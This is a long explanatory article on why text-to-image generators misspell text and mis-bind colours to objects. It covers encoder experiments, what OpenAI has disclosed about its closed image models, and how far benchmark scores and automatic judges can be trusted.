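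### From the encoder to the picture

Liu and colleagues tested whether this affects pictures by training five image generators with different text encoders. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one combined the largest T5 with a small ByT5. All five were diffusion models that copied the first stage of Google's Imagen, which generates images at 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers trained each model for 500,000 steps on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and kept the encoders fixed.

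The DrawText benchmark has two parts. In the spelling part, each generator draws signs with a single word on them, four times per word. The test uses 100 words from each WikiSpell frequency group. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the signs, and only fully correct words count. The creative part has 175 prompts, written with a graphic designer, for images containing anything from one letter to a whole sentence.

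The generators with ByT5 beat those with T5 by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and by more than 30 on the rarest. Size doesn't explain this, because the smaller ByT5 encoder also did better, though it is 43% smaller than the largest T5. ByT5 was trained on over 100 languages and about 70 times less English than T5, which should have made it worse at English signs, so its access to individual letters is the likelier reason for its success. The OCR software may have understated the gap. In a manual check of 128 pictures, 34% of the apparent errors with ByT5 were correct spellings, compared with 9% for T5.

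Only the T5 generators drew "accomidate" for "accommodate" or "debust" for "debut". When the prompt asked for irregular past tenses such as "fought", the T5 generators wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of the pictures, producing words like "fighted". The ByT5 generators never did this. A drawing error wouldn't produce "fighted", which is a sensible guess at the spelling from the word's meaning.

The T5 generators also repeated their mistakes. They misspelled at least 10% of the most common words in all four pictures, while the ByT5 generators spelled every word in that group correctly at least once. In more than 100 attempts at "exquisite", the larger T5 generator never spelled it correctly. If the prompt's vectors don't contain the spelling, starting again from different noise won't supply it.

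### Is CLIP to blame in Stable Diffusion?

CLIP also reads subword tokens, so this explanation plausibly applies to Stable Diffusion. *TextPixs* (Gillani, Shah and colleagues, 2025) states as fact that CLIP represents what "OPEN" means but not its sequence of four letters. The DALL-E 2 paper more cautiously calls it "possible" that CLIP's vectors don't precisely encode spelling.

In the most direct test, Zhao and Lian (2023, *UDiffText*) took a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that fills in missing parts of pictures and replaced its text encoder, CLIP, with one that reads letters. They had the model restore a blanked-out word, then added further changes one at a time.

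| Setting | Words drawn correctly |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 with CLIP | 8% |
| Letter encoder instead of CLIP | 40% |
| Plus training that ties each letter's attention to its place in the picture | 54% |
| Plus training against a text-recognition model | 65% |
| Plus correction of neglected letters during generation | 76% |

Replacing CLIP clearly helped, but the tokens were not the only thing that changed. Zhao and Lian also trained the new encoder to match pictures of printed words, and they retrained the cross-attention layers on pictures of text. Any of these changes could account for part of the jump from 8% to 40%.

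A second experiment, in *Glyph-ByT5* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), separates the factors a little better by keeping SDXL's CLIP encoders and adding others. For texts of up to 20 characters, SDXL alone drew 21.7% of the words correctly. Adding a T5 encoder raised this to 48.5%, even though T5 also reads subword tokens. Some of that gain probably came from other changes made at the same time, such as confining the attention in each text box to its own words. Adding a ByT5 encoder instead, which is smaller than the T5 one but reads individual letters, gave 60.5%. Training ByT5 to match its vectors to pictures of printed text then raised the score to 92.6%. In this experiment, learning what letters look like added about 32 points, compared with about 12 from access to the letters themselves.

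CLIP does encode some information about spelling. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, made images of 20,000 nonsense strings and had CLIP match them with the same strings as text. CLIP picked the right image for a given text 79% of the time, and the right text for a given image 62% of the time. For real words, the figures were 91% and 76%. A random guess would be right once in 20,000 tries, so CLIP's text vectors must contain a good deal of information about letters. But random strings differ in most of their letters, so rough information about spelling may be enough to tell them apart. Unlike common words, they also break into short tokens.

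The claim that CLIP causes Stable Diffusion's misspellings is plausible but only partly supported, because none of these studies trained two Stable Diffusion models that differed only in whether the encoder received letters. Liu and colleagues came close to that comparison, but with T5 and ByT5.

### Errors that remain when the letters are available

Liu and colleagues' second conclusion, which gets less attention than their first, concerns the errors that remained with ByT5. Their ByT5 generators still drew "stoping" for "stopping", "experimets" for "experiments" and "posssible" for "possible". They also merged neighboring letters and distorted others. Every type of generator made these errors, but with ByT5 they were sporadic, so the same word could be wrong in one picture and right in the next.

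The generators made more errors on longer texts. For a sign that says "Please refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees", the T5 generator misspelled "refrain", "arguing" and "chimpanzees" in most pictures. The ByT5 generator usually spelled all three correctly but still dropped, repeated or merged letters and whole words. Liu and colleagues call these layout problems and conclude that fixing them requires changes to the image-making network.

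ByT5's vectors contain the correct spelling about 98% of the time, which suggests that a dropped letter gets lost later, when the image network draws the word. The 98% figure comes from a decoder trained specifically to extract spelling, and cross-attention may not extract it as easily, but that would still be a failure in how the image network uses the vectors. The same word also often comes out right in another picture, which again points to the drawing stage.

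The table from *UDiffText* supports this conclusion in a model much closer to ordinary Stable Diffusion. With the letter encoder, 60% of words were still wrong. Training that ties each letter's attention to that letter's position in the image removed some of those errors. The last step, which adapts Attend-and-Excite from objects to letters, raised accuracy from 65% to 76%. A generator can evidently omit a letter in the same way that it omits the frog when prompted for a cat and a frog.

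Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, propose a reason why diffusion networks put well-formed symbols together wrongly. They trained diffusion models on pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. The models soon drew clear digits, but the sums were usually wrong. To find out why, they measured how much the network's output for one digit depends on that digit's own region:

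$$\text{LDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \partial f_R / \partial x_R \rVert^2}{\lVert \partial f_R / \partial x \rVert^2}\right].$$

Here $f_R$ is the output for region $R$, $x$ is the whole noisy picture and $x_R$ is the part inside the region. A ratio of 1 means the network ignores everything outside the region. In a U-Net, the type of network in early Stable Diffusion, the ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training, and only 20.6% of the final pictures had correct sums. In a diffusion transformer, the ratio fell as accuracy rose, and about 90% of the pictures had correct sums. But the transformer reached that accuracy by reproducing combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a new, correct combination.

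These models had no prompts, so the result doesn't directly apply to a generator that has been told what to write, but it suggests how "posssible" could arise. If a generator chooses the letter for each region with little influence from neighboring regions, it may draw the same "s" of "possible" in two regions, or leave out the "n" in "experiments".

Newer generators still misspell some words. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, recent systems draw 83% to 87% of words correctly on a benchmark that asks for two to five separate texts in one picture, and every system's accuracy falls as the number of texts grows.

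### Where the word enters the picture

Researchers can use activation patching to find which parts of a generator determine the word it draws. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used prompts that differed only in that word, such as a sign that says "summer" and one that says "spring". They ran the generator on the "spring" prompt and saved the keys and values that one attention layer computed from the text. Then they ran it on the "summer" prompt, replaced that layer's keys and values with the saved ones, and read the sign with OCR software. They repeated this for every layer through which the prompt reaches the picture.

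| Model | Layers that control the word | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.23% |

These layers are quite specialized. When the saved prompt also described a different scene, the new word appeared on the sign but the old scene stayed. Even the style of the lettering depended on other layers. To change neon writing to graffiti in Stable Diffusion 3, for example, Staniszewski and colleagues had to patch at least seven layers, and doing so also changed the background.

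This evidence comes from interventions on three designs with different encoders, and it shows where information about the word enters the picture. It doesn't show that under 1% of the parameters draw text on their own, because the rest of the network still has to turn that information into strokes. All of these parameters are in attention layers, which is unsurprising because Staniszewski and colleagues searched only those layers.

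The experiment also provides little evidence about why words come out misspelled. It tested whether the generator drew the new word instead of the old one, and patching didn't improve its spelling. In SDXL, the score for letters matching the requested word was 0.35 before patching and 0.32 for the new word afterwards. (Unrelated words score about 0.2 because they share some letters.) In Stable Diffusion 3, the score for the old word fell from 0.54 to 0.27, but the new word reached only 0.33, so patching removed the old word more completely than it installed the new one. The layer may be passing on faulty information from the encoder, damaging good information, or working correctly while a later part of the network drops a letter.

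In a follow-up experiment, Staniszewski and colleagues fine-tuned the three SDXL layers on about 74,000 pictures that contain text. The matching score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on plain signs, but only from 0.32 to 0.33 in more elaborate scenes. Fine-tuning other sets of three layers helped much less and sometimes made the text worse. But like the repairs for binding errors, this improvement doesn't show what the original fault was.

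### Training data, lost detail and unfamiliar strings

Gillani and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that clean, legible text is rare in the web images that these generators learn from. Text in general is common, however. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the accompanying image, or 30% when they allowed for small recognition errors.

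So most captions don't fully describe the writing in their pictures, and better captions seem to help. Koh, Park and Song (2024), in *Improving Text Generation on Images with Synthetic Captions*, fine-tuned SDXL on 688 anime pictures with signs. The model drew text more accurately when they corrected more of the captions to include the signs' text. Their best model also trained on pictures of plain text. It got 19% of characters wrong for "flower", compared with 54% for the original SDXL, but 75% wrong for "aqua", compared with 59%. They reported this error rate for only four words, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

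The training goal may also cause misspellings. Zhao and Lian note that the usual diffusion loss measures the average difference between pixels, which is a poor measure of whether a letter is correct. Turning a "P" into an "R" takes one short stroke, so the mistake raises the loss very little. This would explain why training against a text-recognition model helped.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder could well add errors to very small lettering, since a letter 16 pixels high is only two cells high in the compressed picture. The visual tokenizers of autoregressive generators can do the same. But the autoencoder can't be the main cause of misspelled shop signs, because *UDiffText* and *Glyph-ByT5* greatly improved spelling in Stable Diffusion models without replacing it. The generators that Liu and colleagues trained also dropped and merged letters, even though they work directly on pixels and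 have no autoencoder.

Familiarity also affects spelling. Koh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned SDXL failed more often on random letters than on real words, although they give no figures. They suspect the cause is the model's heavy training on logos and signs, along with CLIP's poor handling of characters. If the errors came from a lack of access to individual letters, random strings should, if anything, be easier, because they break into short tokens that reveal more of their spelling.

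Liu and colleagues also report that, on DrawText, character-aware encoders raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. Rare words were harder to draw with either kind of encoder. Yet in WikiSpell, the largest T5 and ByT5 both spelled the rarest words about as well as the most common ones. The extra difficulty must therefore arise mostly in the image network, which was trained on few or no pictures containing rare words. Rare words are probably also longer, which gives the network more chances to drop a letter.

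Correctly spelled unfamiliar strings don't seem to look worse than correctly spelled words. *TIQA* (2026) had five generators draw "world", its anagram "wrodl" and the nonword "wuzxh", and asked people to rate the correctly spelled results. The ratings for the three strings largely overlapped. The generators can evidently form the letters of a nonword well, so their difficulty with random strings may lie more in choosing and ordering the letters.

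### Do spelling and binding errors have the same causes?

The DALL-E 2 paper says its generator's trouble with text is "likely related" to its trouble with binding. Zhao and Lian also suspect a close link, and their results partly support it. Both kinds of error can arise when cross-attention neglects part of the prompt or applies it to the wrong part of the image, and both become rarer when researchers correct the attention. A picture with several signs involves both problems, since the generator has to spell each text correctly and put it on the right sign.

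The encoder problems are different, however, because spelling requires information about what is inside a word, while binding requires information about which words belong together. An encoder can supply one without the other. Human raters who compared the generators from Liu and colleagues on general prompts preferred the one with ByT5 for text, but the one with T5 for most other kinds of prompt. The ByT5 generator spelled much better but did particularly badly on colors, sometimes producing a yellow banana when the prompt asked for a red one. A generator that combined both encoders kept most of the gain in spelling and followed other prompts about as well as the one with T5 alone.

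Spelling and binding errors also have different remedies. Teaching an encoder the shapes of letters can greatly improve a generator's spelling, but there is no reason for it to help the generator color a red apple and a green bag correctly. Separating the vectors for "apple" and "bag" is a remedy for binding errors, and it gives the generator no information about the letters in "bakery". A flawless shop sign from a closed generator is therefore weak evidence about how it binds colors to objects, and correct colors are equally weak evidence about how it spells.

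## What is known about how the closed generators work?

OpenAI has described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive. When it launched a successor in April 2026, it declined to say whether the new model used autoregression, diffusion or both. The generators are also part of larger systems in which a language model can rewrite the prompt, plan the picture and check the result. Any of these steps could correct the colors of an apple and a bag, or the letters on a shop sign, without changing the network that draws the picture.

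### What OpenAI stated in March 2025

The label "autoregressive" comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document on the risks of an image generator based on GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time. OpenAI writes that its earlier DALL-E "operates as a diffusion model", while the new generator is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The sentence introduces a list of new abilities and risks, and OpenAI gives no details with it about the text encoder, the visual tokenizer or the order in which the model makes the pieces of an image.

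The word "embedded" is also ambiguous. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI places image generation "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, which suggests a single network for text and images. But in describing its safety measures, OpenAI writes that the chat model can refuse to start image generation, and that a filter runs after a call to the "4o image generation tool". So the chat model apparently sends requests to the generator much as it would to a search engine or a calculator. Both descriptions could be true if one network serves as both the chat model and the generator. Outsiders can't tell whether the generator receives the user's own words, the whole conversation or a prompt that the chat model has written.

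Many of Stable Diffusion's errors begin in its text encoder, but GPT-4o's generator may not need a separate encoder like CLIP if GPT-4o itself processes the prompt. PaLM's spelling and LLaMa3's handling of adjectives suggest that better text vectors could explain much of the improvement. A diffusion generator could use such vectors too.

In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI claimed that other systems struggle with about 5 to 8 objects, while the new one can handle 10 to 20, and that "tighter binding of objects to their traits and relations" gives users better control. This claim is about the pictures, and OpenAI gave no error rates to support it. OpenAI also wrote that it trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, then used "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run. It has since marked the post as outdated.

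The Verge reported at launch that the system generates images from left to right and top to bottom, and that Gabriel Goh, who led the work on image generation, speculated that this could be why it was better at text and binding. Goh was in a good position to know, but OpenAI had changed several other things, including the training data, the post-training and the connection to a large language model. To separate their effects, someone would have to train versions that differ in only one of them. The Verge also quotes a description of the progress on text as "many months of small improvements", which sounds more like gradual training and tuning than the effect of a single design choice.

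### The whiteboard

One of the sample pictures on OpenAI's website contains a more specific hint. It shows a board covered in writing about image generation, which heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* calls an "Easter egg". The writing mentions "one big autoregressive transformer", but a small diagram at the bottom right shows tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to produce pixels.

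Taken literally, the diagram describes a hybrid generator. A hybrid design wouldn't contradict the system card, since a company could reasonably call a system autoregressive if an autoregressive transformer determines what goes into the picture and a diffusion network only fills in the detail.

The sample image is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI made it to show what the generator could draw, not to document the design. If OpenAI's staff dictated the words on the board, the diagram came from people who probably knew the architecture, but they may have simplified it or sketched an idea they didn't use. If the generator made up the words, they provide almost no evidence, because a model can't directly inspect its own architecture. The image makes a hybrid more plausible for the March 2025 model but isn't evidence about later ones.

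The heise article, which presents its account as hypotheses, also reports that users waiting for an image first saw a coarse picture, which a sharp version then replaced line by line from the top. This fits row-by-row generation, but OpenAI controls what ChatGPT displays, and the animation may not match the computation behind it. Yan and colleagues, whom heise cites, instead tried to infer the design from finished pictures and concluded that a diffusion stage was likely.

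### What the token counts suggest

OpenAI's pricing information contains a better clue. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that GPT Image models before GPT Image 2 work by "first producing specialized image tokens". Cost and waiting time are proportional to the number of tokens, which depends on the size and quality of the picture:

| Quality | 1024 × 1024 | 1024 × 1536 (portrait) | 1536 × 1024 (landscape) |
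|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 272 | 408 | 400 |
| Medium | 1,056 | 1,584 | 1,568 |
| High | 4,160 | 6,240 | 6,208 |

OpenAI doesn't explain these numbers, but all nine fit one formula:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{rows} \times (\text{columns} + 1).$$

At low quality, the grid has one cell for every 64 by 64 pixels, so a square picture has 16 rows and 16 columns and needs 16 × 17 = 272 tokens. The cells are 32 pixels wide at medium quality and 16 at high quality. A portrait picture needs slightly more tokens than a landscape one with the same number of pixels because the formula adds one token per row, and a portrait picture has more rows.

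The additional token in each row could mark the end of the row. Such a marker makes sense for a model that writes a picture row by row, as The Verge described, and less sense for one that removes noise from the whole picture at once. This is an inference from a price list, but it agrees with the system card. The guide's description also covers GPT-Image-1.5, the December 2025 model, so the evidence extends to that model too.

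The token counts are consistent with a diffusion stage. At low quality, each token stands for 4,096 pixels, compared with 64 in Google's Parti, so whatever turns the tokens into pixels has to supply a lot of detail. A small letter may fit entirely within the area one token covers. The generator could then choose the right word and still produce a smudge, because a separate decoder draws the strokes. The Verge reported that the 2025 generator tended to fail on very small text.

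GPT Image 2 doesn't follow this pattern. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens and lists a high-quality square picture at $0.211, which works out to about 7,000 tokens. The portrait format has 50% more pixels but costs $0.165, or about 5,500 tokens. OpenAI notes that a larger picture sometimes needs fewer tokens than a smaller one. The company may have changed how it divides pictures into tokens, replaced the architecture, or only changed its billing. The older token counts are therefore not evidence that GPT Image 2 is autoregressive.

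### From Images 2.0 to Images 2.6

GPT Image 2 is the developers' name for the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI launched in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the company called it only a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it uses a diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid approach. Given that refusal, the phrase "GPT for images" is poor evidence that the model is autoregressive, as GPT language models are when they write one token at a time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers safety tests and contains no statement about the architecture.

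OpenAI released the next version, Images 2.5, on September 8, 2026, and announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has a section on "Model Data and Training", but it covers only where the training data came from and how OpenAI filtered it. In one safety test described in the card, OpenAI gave the model questions about biology and cybersecurity and told it to draw a picture containing both its working and its final answer. The company evidently thought the model might be able to work out an answer while drawing. To do this, the model would need some of a language model's knowledge, whatever kind of network produced the pixels.

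Developers can adjust planning and rendering separately in Images 2.6, which OpenAI announced on November 4, 2026 in *Introducing Images 2.6*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, the "complexity" setting controls how much the model plans before rendering, while "quality" controls visual detail such as texture or small lettering. Complexity is high by default. For 2.6, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends higher complexity for dense text, complex layouts and relationships between objects, but warns that it can also introduce unwanted changes.

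One would expect a hybrid generator to have separate settings for planning and rendering, but they would also suit a system that writes a plan in ordinary words and passes it to a diffusion network, or one in which a single autoregressive model produces both the plan and the picture. OpenAI's descriptions of the setting don't specify what the plan consists of, so they don't favor any particular architecture. But they make it likely that spelling and binding in 2.6 depend partly on work the system does before it draws anything.

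The newer versions are also faster. OpenAI reports that 2.5 cut waiting times by up to half compared with 2.0, and that 2.6 is 50% faster than before. Moving away from generating one token at a time could explain these gains, but so could fewer tokens, a smaller network or better hardware.

### How the surrounding steps could remove an error

OpenAI has documented several steps around the image model: prompt rewriting, reasoning before drawing, web search and checking the output. Not every picture goes through all of them. A developer can send a prompt to the image model through the Image API, or use the Responses API, in which a chat model calls the image model as a tool.

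In OpenAI's Responses API, the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" before the image model receives it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt adds the sentence "The otter is wearing an orange scarf." The user may therefore credit the image model with resolving an ambiguity that the chat model had already removed.

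Such a revision could help even a generator with Stable Diffusion's faults. Because CLIP's first layer mostly links nearby words, putting each color next to its object should reduce mistakes. Leakage could still occur, because words in one sentence can affect the vectors of words in the next.

Rewriting could improve spelling in other ways. If the user asks for "a bakery sign", the chat model can supply the exact text, and it can also correct the user's typos or shorten a long slogan. It can't directly supply letters that the image model's text encoder doesn't receive, though writing a difficult word as separate letters might help. The API returns the revised prompt along with the picture, so developers can at least see how the prompt was rewritten. OpenAI describes automatic revision only for the Responses API, but the Image API may also revise some prompts.

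The Next Web reports that in its "thinking mode", ChatGPT Images 2.0 plans the composition and reasons about the spatial relationships between objects before it draws. For "a red apple and a green bag", it might plan to put the apple at the far left and the bag at the far right, which would help an image model that tends to let colors leak between neighboring objects. For a poster, the system could choose the wording and line breaks in advance, so the image model would only have to copy them.

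In its safety tests, OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to elicit images that break its rules. Without thinking, 22.0% of the pictures broke them. With thinking, over repeated runs of the same prompts, 6.7% did. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model's training, which teaches it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Someone who saw only the pictures might conclude that the image model had become worse at drawing forbidden scenes, even though, by OpenAI's account, the change came before the drawing stage. The tests didn't concern binding or spelling, and OpenAI doesn't confirm that the same image network draws in both modes.

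Web search mainly supplies facts. According to The Next Web, the knowledge built into Images 2.0 ends in December 2025, so a search could find the spelling of a new restaurant's name or the colors of a new team's shirts. It could help little with the apple and the bag, whose colors are already in the prompt. If the system also used pictures from the web as references, an object's color could reach the image model without being described in words. OpenAI's API accepts reference images from users, but the system card mentions only "live web search data" and doesn't specify whether that includes pictures.

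The last step is checking. Images 2.0 can "double-check its output", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). Suppose that the image model gets a share $p$ of its pictures wrong, that the checker catches a share $q$ of the wrong ones and never rejects a correct one, and that the system redraws until a picture passes. If each attempt is independent of the others, the share of wrong pictures that users see is

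$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

With invented values of $p$ = 30% and $q$ = 90%, users would see errors in about 4% of pictures, although the image model would still get 30% of its attempts wrong. OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to put real numbers into this formula. The system might check only some pictures, redraw only once, or edit the faulty part instead of starting again.

Redrawing works best on errors that appear in only some attempts, such as a dropped letter, and does little about errors that the image model makes every time. The T5 generator never spelled "exquisite" correctly, so even a perfect checker would have had no correct image to accept. To fix such an error, the system would have to change the prompt, edit the picture or use a different image model.

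These steps evidently don't remove every error, because OpenAI still warns in its guide that GPT Image models can have trouble with "precise text placement and clarity" and with exact layouts.

### What OpenAI has stated about each model

| Model | Date | What OpenAI states about the architecture | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Autoregressive, embedded in ChatGPT; produces image tokens first | What encodes the prompt; whether a diffusion stage turns the tokens into pixels |
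| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | Produces image tokens first | Whether it predicts them one at a time; how they become pixels |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | A "generalist model"; OpenAI declined to specify further | Whether it is autoregressive, diffusion or hybrid; whether both modes use the same image network |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Nothing in the system card | The type of generator, the text encoder and any visual tokenizer |
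| Images 2.6 | November 2026 | Plans before rendering, with a separate setting for each | What the plan consists of; what kind of network renders it |

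## How much better are the closed generators, and can the scores be trusted?

On standard benchmarks, the newest closed generators make only a small fraction of the binding and spelling errors that were common in 2022 and 2023, and human judges confirm most of this improvement. The scores are less reliable for ranking the leading generators or for showing whether the old errors have disappeared completely, because most benchmarks use another AI model to grade the pictures and many prompts are now too easy to reveal differences.

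### How a picture becomes a score

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts. Some test binding by asking for two objects in two colors, such as "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple". *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the marking works. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of labeled photographs, looks for a toilet and an apple and outlines each one. If it can't find one of them, the picture fails. Otherwise, the program cuts out each object, masks the background, and has CLIP choose the best match from ten colors. The picture passes only if CLIP chooses white for the toilet and red for the apple. The generator's score is the percentage of pictures that pass.

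CLIP's weakness at binding doesn't matter here, because each cutout contains only one object, but the color check can still go wrong. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) shows a picture for this prompt that failed because the check returned pink for the apple. Another, for "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog", failed because the check returned brown for the racket. Kamath and colleagues say the masking works badly on objects with holes, so the cutout may have included the background between the strings.

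T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, splits each attribute prompt into phrases and has a vision-language model answer a yes-or-no question about each phrase, such as "a white toilet?" or "a red apple?" The score is the product of the probabilities of "yes", so a picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, would score 0.54. An average of these scores, such as the 0.377 that Zarei and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on color prompts, is therefore not the share of correct pictures. The vision-language model also has to match colors to objects itself, because it is given the whole picture. If it mixes up colors, it may answer "yes" to "a red apple?" when the toilet is red and the apple is white.

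For spelling, a program compares the OCR software's reading with the requested text. Some benchmarks, such as DrawText, count only completely correct words, so a sign that reads "BAKRERY" scores zero. Others count characters:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and extra letters, and $N$ is the length of the requested text. "BAKRERY" has one extra letter and "BAKERY" has six letters, so the error rate is only 17%. The OCR software's own mistakes also count against the generator and, as the manual check by Liu and colleagues suggests, can distort the error rates of good spellers the most.

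### From DALL-E 3 to GPT-Image-1.5

A newer approach is to give the whole job to a general-purpose model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, wrote 600 prompts with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and attached a list of test points to each. Gemini then looks at each picture and decides, point by point, whether it satisfies the prompt. It also judges the lettering, without separate OCR software. A score is the percentage of test points that pass. These are some of the results for short English prompts:

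| Generator | Attributes | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 44.66 | 0.00 |
| DALL-E 3 | 75.76 | 24.43 |
| GPT-4o | 94.01 | 89.24 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91.95 | 95.65 |
| "GPT-4o-1.5" | 96.33 | 97.39 |

DALL-E 3 is OpenAI's diffusion generator from 2023, and Nano Banana Pro is a closed generator from Google. The "GPT-4o" row refers to OpenAI's first GPT Image model, and "GPT-4o-1.5" is almost certainly GPT-Image-1.5. The tests ended in March 2026, a month before OpenAI launched GPT Image 2.

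The attribute scores are a limited measure of binding because they combine color with quantity, facial expression, material, shape and size. DALL-E 3 already scored about 92 on color, and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 100. Much of the gain in attributes came from quantity, which rose from 60 to 91, and expression, which rose from 63 to 92. Some color test points involve binding, as in a prompt with a huge blue gear and a much smaller red one, but the color score combines these with prompts for a single colored object. A separate score for combining several elements and their attributes in one picture rose from 64 to 98.

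The gain in text is far larger, but it is based on only 87 test points and depends on the language. Google's Imagen 4 Ultra scored 89 on text in English but 7 in Chinese, while its attribute score was 92 in English and 91 in Chinese. A generator can evidently fail to spell in another script and still handle attributes about as well. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 94 on text for short Chinese prompts, so its improvement isn't limited to English.

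### Judges that fall behind the generators

When GenEval was new, its verdicts matched human judgment on 83% of pictures. To find out whether they still do, Kamath and colleagues had people mark pictures from eight generators, with three people for every picture and more than 23,000 answers in all. This table compares the two sets of scores for six of the generators:

| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
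|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the growing gap between an automatic benchmark's scores and human judgment as the tested models change. The gap reached 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's closed generator, also known as Nano Banana. The claimed improvement of a new generator over the previous best is often just 2 or 3 points.

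The likely cause is the object detector. Dining tables in COCO photographs usually have chairs or people around them. The detector labeled a dining table drawn by Bagel, an open generator from 2025, as a bench. It also labeled a toothbrush as a bird when Bagel drew one above a bus, as requested.

Drift can reverse rankings. GenEval placed Gemini below Bagel, although people scored Gemini highest of all eight models. Drift also makes progress look smaller, at least on this benchmark. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, the GenEval score rose by 31 points, while the score from human judges rose by 51.

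An audit in 2026 supports this. Mun and colleagues built a system, also called EPIC, that checks an open generator's pictures and edits or redraws those that fail. GenEval rejected 227 of EPIC's final pictures, but GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judged 190 of those (84%) to be correct, including 75 of the 90 rejected on color attribution prompts. Counting those 75 as correct would raise EPIC's color attribution score from 77.5% to about 96%.

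This is weaker evidence than the human study, because GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes. The audit covered only rejected pictures, so it couldn't find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted. EPIC had also checked its own pictures before GenEval scored them, which probably increased the share of correct pictures among the rejected ones.

Replacing the detector with a question-answering model doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues asked three successive versions of the vision-language model Qwen-VL whether pictures showed what their prompts described. Each version agreed less well with people about generators released after it. Asking a separate question about every object, attribute and relation reduced this drift, but even this method can be far off, this time by scoring too high. On the harder prompts of GenEval 2, it gave Gemini 44.6 for whole prompts, while human judges gave it 31.0.

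### When almost every picture passes

Kamath and colleagues also used longer, rewritten versions of the GenEval prompts. With these, four recent generators received human scores between 94.8% and 96.7%. Each score comes from 553 pictures, so its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{553}} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Two equally good generators could easily differ by 2 points through chance alone, so these scores can't establish which of the four is best.

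Small differences in reliability matter more when a prompt has many requirements. If a generator meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $n$ with probability $p^n$. A generator that meets each requirement 99% of the time is barely better than one at 97% when a prompt has one requirement, but with ten requirements the first succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 74%.

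The prompts in GenEval 2 have between three and ten requirements. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Human judges found that Gemini met 84.4% of the individual requirements but only 31.0% of whole prompts. If Gemini had an independent 84.4% chance of meeting each requirement, it would succeed on 60% of prompts with three requirements and 18% of prompts with ten. The actual rates were 58% and 4%. Long prompts contain more counts and spatial relations, which Gemini met only about 70% of the time, and this may partly explain the shortfall.

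UniGenBench++ has a ceiling too. Ten leading generators all passed the same 46% of its test points on every attempt, so those points don't help compare them. Wang and colleagues therefore also scored the ten on a harder subset, which they selected by looking at where weaker generators failed. On that subset, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 13 points to 22.

GPT-Image-1.5's color score of 100 in UniGenBench++ has a similar weakness. It shows that color errors are rare on these prompts, but a generator with a faulty mechanism that only occasionally affects the picture could get the same score. The color scores move in steps of 1/120, which suggests that each comes from 120 judgments. A generator that makes a color error 2.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 120.

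### Prompts chosen because generators fail them

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a benchmark designed to find what the leading generators still can't do. Its 801 prompts average 199 words and cover nine areas, including counting, physics and lettering. One prompt describes 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Another describes a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing toward the setting sun.

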